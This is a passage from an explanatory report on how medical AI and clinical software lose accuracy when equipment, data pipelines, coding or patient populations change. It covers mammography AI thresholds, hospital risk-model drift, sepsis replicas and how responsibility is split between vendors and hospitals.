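Hologic knew what its upgrade did to the images, but it was not involved in running Mia and could not see the scores. Kheiron knew that its model had not changed, but it did not control the machines, and during the evaluation it had access to the women's outcomes only for the sample the researchers gave it. The screening service had the outcomes and the images but could not inspect the inner workings of either product. Its own readers were doing as well as before, so nothing in its daily work suggested that the upgrade mattered.

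If Mia had been in live use, Kheiron and the service could both have said truthfully that they had not changed the AI, and Hologic could have said that its upgrade worked as intended. The extra recalls came from the combination of Hologic's upgrade and Kheiron's fixed threshold.

The researchers found the cause because the machines automatically recorded their software version in every image. This record is more dependable than Boston's handwritten change log because it doesn't rely on someone deciding to log an upgrade, but it is awkward to use. Manufacturers store the processing details in different parts of the image header, and some of the fields are private, with little public documentation.

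There are also many software versions and settings to keep track of. Mackenzie and colleagues collected headers from 498 British machines between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines each used different processing settings, and one Siemens configuration was named after the unit that used it. Suppliers sometimes adjust the processing to suit local readers, so a screening service could disrupt its own AI by asking for images its staff find easier to read.

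### Who should reset the threshold

Setting a threshold requires a calculation that the AI vendor is usually better equipped to do, since it takes images with known outcomes and some statistical skill. It also requires choosing how many healthy women to recall for each additional cancer found, which is a matter for the screening service and national policy.

Using a formula to set the threshold can hide that choice. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) set thresholds for three devices together and then for each separately, using the Youden index, which maximizes the sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged). A percentage point of either counts equally, but if ten in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a one-point gain in specificity avoids about ten unnecessary recalls, while a one-point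 gain in sensitivity finds a tenth of a cancer on average. The formula therefore gives one extra cancer found the same weight as roughly 100 unnecessary recalls, which a screening service might or might not consider reasonable.

The Aberdeen researchers considered letting services adjust their own thresholds, but thought many would lack the data or expertise, so they suggested a national framework instead. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), the AI developer used 10,000 cases from each of two English centers to set local thresholds, and said it would do the same before any clinical use in the national program.

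However, one calibration will not last, because mammography software keeps changing. In a sample of British screening images from 2016 to 2022, Goldring and colleagues found at least six versions of the Selenia Dimensions software. Cancers are also rare, so a service needs time after each upgrade to collect enough cases to recalibrate. Kheiron's sample contained so few cancers from after the Aberdeen upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 more.

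The same service later used Mia in live screening. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that Mia acted as an extra check on women whom the human readers had decided not to recall, and helped find 11 more cancers among 10,889 women. The team paused all hardware and software changes to the machines during the seven-month study. This removed one source of drift, but a service cannot postpone upgrades forever.

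Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began, because the machines now ran software version 1.10. Time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds derived from the older images. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier evaluation. De Vries and colleagues mention natural variation and the new machine software as possible reasons. Mia had also moved to version 3, so the cause cannot be determined from the comparison. If recalls had tripled again, Kheiron could have pointed to its advice, and the dispute would have been about why nobody followed it.

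In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report running Google's system silently alongside normal care at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24. Its initial thresholds were based on images from about 2016. After two weeks, the researchers compared its recall rates with those of the first human reader and had to raise the thresholds.

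| | AI recall rate at first | First reader at the time | AI recall rate after the reset | First reader at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI's recall rate to stay within two percentage points of the first reader's. The reset achieved this at the first service but not at the second. The AUC was 0.98 in the older images and in live use, so the system ranked women as well as before. As in Aberdeen, the newer Hologic machines may have contributed. In the team's older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also list two other possible causes, human readers who had become more selective and a changing mix of cases, but do not say how much each contributed. They used recall rates because cancer outcomes were not yet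 available. Recall rates give a practical early warning, but they can also rise because more of the women have cancer.

Monitoring the AI's scores can reveal a shift even sooner. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, 2023) describes how the AI vendor Therapixel compared the distribution of scores at four American centers with a reference for the same AI version and machine manufacturer. The correlations were between 0.975 and 0.998. When the team deliberately compared one center's Hologic scores with a Fuji reference, the correlation fell to 0.374, below the proposed alarm level of 0.95. Such an alarm shows that the scores have shifted but doesn't identify the cause, which could also be a change in the population of women screened.

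Roschewitz and colleagues propose correcting the scores automatically. Their method converts each new score to the old score at the same rank. If the top 10% of women used to score above 0.30 and now score above 0.40, a new score of 0.40 becomes 0.30. The method doesn't require knowing which women had cancer, and it worked well with 500 new cases, which many sites collect within days. But it assumes that the share of women with cancer has stayed about the same. If a service began screening women at higher risk, their scores should rise, and the method would cancel the rise. The team therefore advises against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, so someone must first establish what changed. Regulators would also have to approve the automatic correction in advance.

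### When the AI vendor makes the change

A new version of the AI itself is easier to study, because researchers can run the old and new versions on the same images. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a ScreenPoint Medical product. They used 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018, all from one model of Siemens machine. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk.

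| Examinations that scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version is better overall, with an AUC of 0.976 instead of 0.949 for cancers found at screening. But radiologists had already found all of those cancers without the AI, so the rise to 93.5% means that Transpara's scores matched their findings more often, not that it found additional cancers. The new version also gave a 10 to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. If radiologists see the scores, they may recall more healthy women, although Larsen and colleagues could not measure this from old examinations.

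The update would also increase radiologists' workload. In a large Swedish trial of version 1.7, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. Under that rule, version 2.1 would send about 550 more examinations per 100,000 to a second radiologist. That is a modest increase in work for a better model, but a manager who had not heard about the update would not know why it had happened.

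The chance that a woman with a score of 10 had a cancer found at screening barely rose, from 5.4% to 5.5%. Lower scores changed more, with the share of examinations that scored 1 falling from 12.2% to 9.0% and the share that scored 2 rising from 5.0% to 9.1%. A service with a special rule for the lowest score would apply it to fewer women after the update. Individual scores can also change while totals stay stable. Among the 200 cancers found between screening rounds, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it. Eleven cancers found at screening also dropped below 10, which surprised the researchers.

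A customer could repeat this kind of comparison before accepting an update, using a fixed set of old images as a regression test. British researchers ran two versions of another product, Lunit's Insight MMG, on 600 cases from the tests that human readers take and found no significant difference in overall accuracy. But a fixed set cannot show the effect of an equipment upgrade, because the old images never pass through the new processing software. Isolating the effect of an upgrade like Aberdeen's would require processing the same raw images with both versions of the machine's software, but clinics rarely keep raw images.

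## Hospital risk models whose accuracy fell

The Aberdeen researchers could isolate the effect of one software upgrade because the mammography machines received it on different dates. This kind of comparison is rarely possible for a model that predicts risk from a patient's whole record. Such a model may have thousands of inputs, and the patients, the treatments and the software that delivers the data can all change within a year. A drop in its accuracy often has several causes, and the parties need to know how much each contributed.

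### Dividing a gap in two

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that infects the bowel, and patients often catch it in hospital. Researchers at University of Michigan Health trained a model on hospital stays from 2013 to 2017 to predict which inpatients would test positive for it. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes running this model daily on live data from July 2020 to June 2021. The test covered 26,864 stays, and clinicians did not see its scores.

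The model's AUROC was 0.767, slightly below its 0.778 on stored records from the year before. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used in breast screening, is used here to show how well the model ranks infected patients above the others. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The two tests differed in the year and in how the data reached the model. The earlier records came from a research data warehouse, a cleaned-up copy of the hospital's records that received new data between a day and a week late. That was too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a live pipeline with a delay of less than eight hours. After the live test, the team extracted data for the same 26,864 stays from the warehouse.

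| Hospital stays | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live pipeline | 0.767 | 0.189 |

This extra test allowed them to divide the gap:

total gap = temporal shift + infrastructure shift

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

Ötles and colleagues measured temporal shift, the effect of changes in patients and medical practice, by comparing the two years using warehouse data for both (0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005). The result is negative because the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year. They measured infrastructure shift, the effect of extracting and transforming the data differently, by comparing the two data sources for the same patients (0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016). Infrastructure shift therefore accounted for more than the whole gap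 of 0.011, and they conclude that it was the main cause.

That conclusion is tentative because only 188 of the patients in the live test had the infection, which makes the estimates imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so accuracy may not have fallen at all. The infrastructure effect was not statistically significant either.

The other qualification is that the Brier score leads to the opposite conclusion. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. It worsened by about 0.025, and nearly all of that change arose between the two years rather than between the two sources. The pandemic had apparently made it easier to tell which patients were at higher risk, while making the predicted probabilities less accurate. A vendor and a customer could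 each cite the measure that favored them. The repairs also differ, because recalibration, as in breast screening, can correct probabilities that are too high or too low but cannot restore a model's lost ability to rank patients by risk.

### Tracing the infrastructure loss

Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources for at least one patient on at least one day. Most of these differences were rare, and many had little effect on the scores. To find which ones affected accuracy, the team took the live data from the first half of the study, replaced one group of inputs at a time with the warehouse version and measured the AUROC again. Replacing the medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, much more than replacing any other group did.

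Even a patient's medication history depended on the pipeline. Recent prescriptions had often not reached the warehouse yet, so the live pipeline had to fill in the last few days from other tables. It also relied on codes that marked earlier visits as inpatient stays, and staff sometimes changed those codes later.

One simpler fault was that the two pipelines processed the same patient location data from the health record differently. Another was a problem with the admissions and transfers feed, which stopped the model from running on 10 of the 356 days. Only 46 patients' highest scores differed by 0.5 or more between the two sources, and 41 of those patients had been in hospital on many of those 10 days.

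Rebuilding the live pipeline can fix the location codes. Records that staff revise after the model has used them, such as a drug order that a doctor cancels, are harder to deal with. The team switched from records of drugs ordered to records of drugs given, which change less afterwards. Ötles and colleagues also want a way to reconstruct what the database contained at any moment. Without one, an investigator who reruns an old prediction may be using inputs that the model never received.

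*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a protocol that saves the model version, the inputs and the output each time someone uses a medical AI system. At an intensive care unit in Bern, a model's risk estimates fell as the latest laboratory results got older, even for patients who were about to deteriorate. Staff at the bedside could not have seen this pattern, but the MedLog records revealed it.

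### Who controls each part

The university's own staff built and ran both pipelines, so the customer was responsible for repairing most of the infrastructure shift. However, the staff did not control the source systems, a health record from Epic and a laboratory system from Soft Computer Consultants. When a hospital buys a model, the vendor may also supply the software that extracts the data, which makes the vendor responsible for part of the infrastructure shift. The vendor also decides which data to test the model on. If it advertises an accuracy figure measured on tidy warehouse data, the customer may see a drop on the first day of live use even though nothing has changed.

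The hospital's departments control only some of the changes that the temporal term measures. They opened new wards for COVID-19 patients, but the pandemic itself was outside their control. The term also includes any technical change that affects both sources equally. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, found significant shifts from changes in laboratory assays, demographics and admission sources. In the Michigan formula, a new assay would count as temporal shift, even though a laboratory manager chose it and a supplier could have warned of its effects.

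The size of each term may also depend on the order in which the team made its changes. It changed the year first and the data source second, and would have needed live data from 2019–20 to do the reverse. The two terms add up to the total in either order, because the result of the extra test is added in one and subtracted in the other.

### Sharing a change among several causes

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles the problem of order by averaging each possible cause's contribution to the change in accuracy over all possible orders. It does this with the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. Here, the members are the possible causes, such as an older population or a new relationship between symptoms and outcomes.

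The method first gives a value to every set of causes, S:

Val(S) = average error if only the causes in S had changed − average error before any change

A cause's share is the amount by which the error rises when that cause joins the ones before it, averaged over every order. With two causes, A and B, there are only two orders:

share of A = ½ × Val(A) + ½ × [Val(A and B) − Val(B)]

Suppose a model predicts how many days longer than average a patient will stay in hospital, and adds one day for each point on a severity index. The index has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the predictions are right on average at every level of severity. Then the hospital opens a ward for sicker patients, which raises the mean to 3. Meanwhile, local nursing homes run short of beds, so each point now adds two days to a stay instead of one.

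The new ward alone adds no error, because the model was already right about sicker patients. The shortage makes the model underestimate each stay by one day per point on the patient's index. This adds the average of the squared index to the squared error, and that average equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. It is 1 + 1 = 2 with the original patients and 9 + 1 = 10 with the sicker ones. The value is therefore 0 for the ward alone, 2 for the shortage alone, and 10 for both.

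| Order of the changes | Share of the new ward | Share of the bed shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, then shortage | 0 | 10 |
| Shortage, then ward | 8 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 6 |

The hospital would prefer the order in which its ward is harmless, while the nursing homes would prefer the one in which the ward causes most of the damage. Averaging the two orders avoids having to choose between them. It assigns the shortage the 2 units it would have caused alone and splits the remaining 8, which arise only in combination, equally between the two causes. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the data shows that half of a joint effect belongs to each side.

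The shares always add up to the total change. A cause that did not change, or that did not affect the error, gets a share of zero, and one that improved accuracy can get a negative share.

### What the method assumes

In most real situations, nobody has observed what would have happened if only one cause had changed. Zhang and colleagues estimate this by reweighting the earlier cases to resemble the new ones in one respect only. If the new patients are older, for example, earlier cases involving older patients count for more.

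This requires three assumptions. The investigators must know which variables influence which, and must have measured all of them. The causes must be able to change independently. Anything that occurs in the new data must also have been possible in the old data, because reweighting cannot produce a kind of case that never occurred.

The hardest requirement to meet in a dispute is probably knowing the direction of influence. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two processes produce the same fall in accuracy. In one, the input affects the outcome, and a change in the input's distribution accounts for the whole fall. In the other, the outcome affects the input, and a change in the outcome's distribution accounts for it. Data alone generally cannot establish which process is at work, so a vendor and a customer who drew different causal diagrams could calculate different shares from the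 same records.

In the main medical demonstration, a simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied it to hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age should matter. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in the Brier score to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6%. This suggests that the 29.5% figure was a useful guide to fixing the model, but nobody knows the correct share because the regions also differed in other ways.

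### Newer methods

Later methods relax some of these requirements. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) do without a detailed causal diagram. They test whether accuracy has fallen sharply for any sizable group of patients, and then whether a change in a few variables could explain the fall. They tried this on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. For one group, about 42% of the patients at the new hospital, it fell by 15.4%.

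The variable most likely responsible was the number of emergency department visits. Both its distribution and its relationship to the outcome seemed to have changed, which can mean that a variable's definition has changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted the number differently. After they corrected this, changes in the patients' characteristics no longer caused a significant loss in any group. As at Michigan, an apparent difference between patients was partly a difference in data processing. The statistics identified which variable to check, but finding the cause still required reading the extraction procedure.

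Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) apply Shapley values to a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, they separate the effect of changing scanners from the effect of changing the experts whose outlines are used to judge the model. When they changed the experts, the experts' share was 7.4 percent on average and the scanners' was 1.6 percent. When they changed the imaging center, the scanners' share was 6.5 percent and the experts' 2.6 percent. The method assigned the larger share to the right cause each time, but the standard deviations were larger than the averages, and the data came from only 53 patients. A single such estimate would be weak evidence in a contract dispute, and Gordaliza and colleagues warn against relying on the results without clinical context.

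*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) explains changes in a model's average prediction instead of its accuracy. The method doesn't require the true outcomes, so a hospital could use it soon after a change like Aberdeen's. It also measures how much of the change it leaves unexplained. In one test on a breast cancer model with 100 decision trees, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on which tree supplied the explanation. The method selects the most complete explanation, which is not necessarily the one closest to the real cause.

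These methods identify variables, but a hospital also needs to know which team to contact. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map of the whole system that links each variable to the team that maintains it. An investigator would use attribution to find the responsible subsystem, then the faulty component, and would look for causes outside the system if neither search succeeded. The investigator could also conclude "cannot determine". The proposal is untested, and it assumes that someone can trace data through every part of the system. That is difficult within one company and harder when the records are split between a vendor and a customer.

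### Replicas of two commercial sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals use software to predict it. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues, most of them at MIT, studied how the accuracy of such predictions changes over time. The paper, published in March 2022, accompanied an investigation by the news outlet STAT. The team did not have access to the commercial models of Epic and another company, Dascena, so they built replicas from the companies' published lists of inputs, using a public dataset of about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

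They trained each replica on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on other patients from those years and on patients from later years. They built each replica both as a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's data hour by hour, and as a logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

| Replica | AUC, 2008–2010 | AUC, 2017–2019 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.525 | 0.204 |
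| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.671 | 0.045 |
| Epic inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.626 | 0.080 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.633 | 0.082 |
| Dascena inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.707 | 0.016 |
| Dascena inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.640 | 0.047 |

By the end of the decade, the neural network with Epic's inputs was barely better than guessing. The researchers suspected the diagnosis codes, because the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in October 2015. The replicas had learned only the old codes, so after the switch they could not recognize a diagnosis of diabetes or heart failure. This is the amiodarone problem from the other Boston hospital on a much larger scale. Reweighting could not have measured the effect of the switch, because it assumes that anything in the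 new data could have occurred in the old data, and the new codes could not have.

Yang and colleagues instead retrained the replicas without the codes. The neural network's decline shrank from 0.204 to 0.045, so the switch in coding convincingly explains most of the original decline. But the logistic regression declined by about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else must have caused its decline. The effect of the coding change therefore depended on how each model used the codes.

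Medical practice had changed too. The study recorded the onset of sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and over the decade they took fewer cultures early in a patient's stay. The average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to intensive care. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a change in when doctors tested for infection, which altered the outcome the replicas had to predict.

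Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found a similar break in the same hospital's data with models that predict deaths. The years fell into two groups, before and after the switch in codes, and the change coincided with worse performance. The researchers had already merged the old and new codes into broad common categories, so a simple conversion table might not have solved the problem.

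These figures come from replicas, not from the products that Epic and Dascena sold. The replicas lacked some of Epic's inputs, and the study did not allow for any retraining that a hospital might have done. Epic's sepsis model at the time was also a form of logistic regression, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so the fall to 0.525 comes from a type of model that Epic was not using. In a separate test at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, the same article reports, the real product had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had stated. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the product did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. Those results are evidence of weak and uneven accuracy, but not of a decline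 over time.

### Causal shares and blame

Even a perfect calculation of causal shares would not determine who should be held responsible for the loss. The method of Zhang and colleagues keeps the model fixed and changes only the data, so it never assigns the model a share. Applied to Aberdeen, a calculation of this kind would attribute the whole jump in recalls to Hologic's upgrade and none of it to Kheiron's model or its threshold, even though Kheiron had never evaluated its product on those machines. A vendor that did nothing while conditions changed would always have a causal share of zero, even if its contract required it to keep the model accurate.

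Someone who acted properly can also account for a large share of the added error. The nursing homes in the example account for six tenths of it, but they had no duty to the model's users. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, mentions new laboratory hardware among the changes that can make a model's predictions fail, but a laboratory may have good reasons to replace its equipment. Beth Israel could hardly have kept the old diagnosis codes, since US rules required hospitals to adopt the new ones.

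That switch had a published date, so a vendor whose model depended on the old codes could have prepared a new version, and a hospital using the model could have asked for a new version or tested the existing one on records with the new codes. Who should have acted depends on what each had agreed or was legally required to do.

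## How health care divides responsibility for software changes

Health care already has checklists, standards and rules that divide duties between vendors and customers, but most cover changes that somebody makes deliberately and knows to be relevant. The amiodarone and mammography cases were harder, because the people who changed the drug code did not know that an alert depended on it, and those who upgraded the X-ray machines did not know that an AI depended on them. A good test of each scheme is therefore to ask who would have to notice and repair a change that neither side knowingly made.

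### Shared responsibility in the United States

The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), an expert committee's report first released in 2011, brought prominence to the idea that vendors and hospitals share responsibility for software safety. The committee divided the work by phase. Before installation, vendors have the largest role and should declare which safety issues they considered and what they did about them. Hospitals should choose a product that suits their needs and works with their other systems. During installation, vendors and hospitals should check together that the product works correctly. After that, hospitals and clinicians do most of the work, with the vendor's help.

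The hospital would therefore be mainly responsible for noticing a fault that appears after years of use. The committee wanted hospitals to keep testing their systems after installation and an independent group to validate the results. It thought the tests important enough to be a condition of accreditation. Such tests could have caught the amiodarone fault years earlier, since the investigator found it by trying the alert on test patients. The committee also recommended central logs and regular backups for reconstructing what had happened, and investigators later used backups to work out how the lead-screening alert had stopped.

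Hospitals can also help each other trace faults. If several customers of one vendor see the same fault in the same week, the product is a likely cause. But the Institute of Medicine committee worried that confidentiality clauses discouraged hospitals from sharing details such as screenshots, and it saw bans on sharing as the most critical barrier to safety.

The US government turned shared responsibility into a checklist of recommended safety practices for electronic health records, called the SAFER Guides. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program for record software, publishes the guides. The 2025 edition has 88 recommendations in seven guides, and an eighth guide repeats the 16 most important. Hospitals rate their own progress on each practice, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented".

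In *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), the guide most relevant to disputes with vendors, ONC asks hospitals to designate staff to test the record system, monitor it continuously and resolve its problems. Hospitals and vendors share other duties. In *Five Strategies for a Safer EHR Modernization Journey*, Sittig, Yackel and Singh (2023) divide responsibilities more concretely for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which is replacing its own record system with a commercial one. The table combines these two sources with the Institute of Medicine's report.

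| Stage | Vendor | Hospital or health system | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Declare the safety issues it considered and how it addressed them | Choose a suitable product | Help to set safety standards |
| Configuration | Pass on good practices learned from other customers | Keep codes, order lists and alert rules complete and accurate | Check that the product works in the local setting |
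| Daily use | Advise on how to monitor the connections between systems | Monitor the system, train users and report problems | Identify and address safety concerns |
| After serious harm | Analyze the product's part in the event | Discuss the vendor's analysis with its own staff | Document the review and share the findings |

Under this division, the hospital was responsible for the amiodarone fault because it had to keep its alert rules accurate. The table is less helpful for a change like the one in Aberdeen. The responsibility to "identify and address safety concerns" would apply to the screening service, the AI vendor and perhaps the maker of the X-ray machines, but the table doesn't establish which of them should have compared the recall rates before and after the upgrade.

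The 2025 edition added a practice for AI, under which AI developers, record vendors and hospitals share responsibility for safety "based on their ability and resources available". Expecting less of a rural clinic than of a software company is reasonable, but each party can also use this wording to argue that the others were better placed to act. If a small hospital has no data scientists and a small vendor has no access to patients' outcomes, nobody has both the ability and the data to notice a change.

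The duty to use the guides also falls only on hospitals. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that Medicare, the federal insurance program, would require hospitals to assess themselves against the guides every year. Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh, two of the guides' main authors, wanted record developers to assess their own products annually too. On the current form, a hospital can tick a box to record that the vendor's software lacks a function needed for a recommended practice, but this doesn't oblige the vendor to add the function, and ONC does not intend the guides for legal compliance. Even willing hospitals don't follow every recommendation. Sittig told The Hospitalist that eight organizations in a 2018 study were following about 75% of the recommendations in an earlier edition.

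### The expert panel's 47 practices

The SAFER Guides cover the whole record system. Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018) give a more detailed list for alerts alone in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*. They collected 72 possible practices from the literature, interviews and their earlier research on malfunctions. They then used the Delphi method, which builds consensus by surveying a panel of experts in successive rounds. In the first round, 28 experts reduced the list to 47 practices in seven categories. Four categories cover designing, building, testing and deploying an alert. The other three cover managing the knowledge behind the alerts, monitoring them and collecting feedback, and organizing the staff who oversee them. In the second round, 25 experts agreed on how important and feasible each practice was.

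Most of these categories cover work by people who know they are creating or changing an alert. Careful building and testing might have kept the stray clauses out of the lead-screening rule, but they would not have helped when the drug classification server was rebooted, because nobody was working on the antiplatelet alert then. Only monitoring and feedback can reveal that kind of change, whoever caused it.

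The experts did not expect every hospital to adopt all 47 practices, because many lack the staff and money. The most robust processes require a data warehouse, a separate copy of the records like the one the Michigan researchers used. The panel also asked which duties belong to the hospital and which to the record vendor, but its list describes an ideal and does not establish who is responsible for a particular fault. Because the list records expert opinion, it is not evidence of how many malfunctions each practice prevents.

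### Why users often cannot tell whose fault it is

Sittig, Belmont and Singh (2018), in *Improving the safety of health information technology requires shared responsibility*, concluded that the idea of shared responsibility had "gained little traction" since the Institute of Medicine's report, and that developers and users still blamed each other for a long list of problems. Self-interest probably explains some of this, but the people who report a fault often can't tell which side caused it.

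Jabin's theory describes digital risk as a cycle of four processes. A risk emerges when a system's design, its configuration and the way people work do not fit together. It stays concealed because the software does not show its internal state and staff work around small problems. It then propagates through components that systems or services share. Recovery depends on a signal that something is wrong, a person with the authority to act, and a workable way to continue care in the meantime.

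These processes reinforce each other. A fault that stays hidden has more time to spread, and when an organization recovers badly, its staff resort to more workarounds, which hide the next fault. A missing result or wrong dose on the screen looks the same to a clinician whether the vendor wrote faulty code, the hospital chose a bad setting or a connection between two systems dropped the data. Jabin adds that reports often describe the last human action, such as selecting the wrong patient, although the screen layout or default settings may have made the mistake likely.

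Jabin based the theory on earlier research, and it still needs testing. Jabin also accepts that some faults are obvious at once. But an earlier study supports the part about reporters. In *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports*, Jabin and Pan (2023) examined 31 software incidents that Swedish health care staff had reported to a national authority between 2019 and 2021. They classified ten as problems with how the software functioned, ten as problems in its connections to other software, and seven as configuration problems. The rest involved connections to devices, the migration of records or the volume of transactions.

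In five of the seven configuration cases, staff thought information had gone missing, but the system was working as configured. Four involved details the system withheld to comply with privacy law, such as information about students' guardians. In the fifth, the system did not display medicines whose prescriptions had expired, and staff thought the prescriptions had been lost. Jabin and Pan classified that case as a harmful event, so a system can contribute to harm even when it works as configured. A vendor could truthfully close such a complaint as "no fault found", but the hospital would still have a problem to solve.

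Each report also contained the staff's account of the event and the manufacturer's conclusion. The two differed in their details, and the researchers combined them because classifying them separately would, they note, have produced different results. A hospital that investigates a fault using only its staff's reports, or only the vendor's reply, may reach a different conclusion from one that reads both.

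Some faults arise when two systems exchange data. A 2014 classification by Sittig, Classen and Singh, reproduced in a presentation published by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2017), has a separate category for cases where software works as designed and the hospital configured and used it correctly, but it loses or corrupts data in the exchange. In one example, a doctor ordered extended-release morphine, but an error in the table that translated orders between two systems changed it to the immediate-release form. The doctor and the pharmacist could each have checked their own software and found nothing wrong.

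Comparing sites can help narrow the search for a cause. The American Medical Association's *Everybody has responsibilities for fixing EHRs* (2019) discusses how one record system performed the same function differently at different hospitals. The association's chief medical information officer attributed the differences to local decisions during installation and to the other systems connected to the record. If a fault appears at only one of several hospitals using the same version, the vendor's code alone is less likely to be the cause, though it may still contain a weakness that only one hospital's setup exposes.

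### Assigning tasks by name

One objection to shared responsibility is that a duty everyone has can easily go unperformed. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and it occurs within hospitals as well as between hospitals and their vendors. Sittig and colleagues warned the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had more than 1,200 sites of care and 9.2 million patients, that monitoring works less well when different parts of an organization are responsible for fixing safety problems. They proposed a single central body with its own staff and budget, which could investigate serious events, inspect sites at random and work with the vendor on design and testing.

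A central body would have a clear duty to notice a change, whoever had caused it. It could also make the rest of the organization repair its own settings. But it could not repair the vendor's code, so the department would still depend on the vendor to fix some faults.

The usual reply to the objection is that the parties can share responsibility for the outcome as long as each task has a named owner. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, proposes that every such AI tool have a named clinical owner and that the hospital keep its own record of the version in use instead of relying on the vendor's. A new version, a new device, an altered data feed or a different patient population should lead to a reassessment. The paper also proposes that the hospital decide in advance what fall in accuracy or increase in false alarms would make it restrict or pause the tool.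 This last proposal matters most for unexplained changes, because the owner can respond to a change before finding out who caused it.

*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the first 18 months in which a teaching hospital in Hebei Province, China, used AI tools for triage before consultations, cancer case discussions and the monitoring of drug levels. The hospital temporarily suspended one of these uses because it was unclear who had authority over updates. It also documented roles and decision rights across its clinical and technical teams and kept a log of model versions. The suspension was cautious, and it was probably easier because the hospital ran the platform itself. A customer that rents a tool from a vendor can stop using it but may not be able to stop the vendor from updating it.

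One common format for naming owners is a RACI table, which lists who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, include this kind of table among their templates for hospitals and vendors, which they present as illustrations that nobody has yet validated. An invented version for an upgrade like Aberdeen's might look like this, with the consultation column left out:

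| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Must hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce upgrades to the X-ray machines | Equipment maker | Screening service's equipment manager | AI vendor |
| Compare the AI's recall rates before and after | Service's data analyst | Service's clinical lead | AI vendor |
| Calculate a new threshold | AI vendor | Service's clinical lead | Human readers |
| Pause the AI if recalls pass an agreed limit | Service's IT staff | Service's clinical lead | AI vendor |

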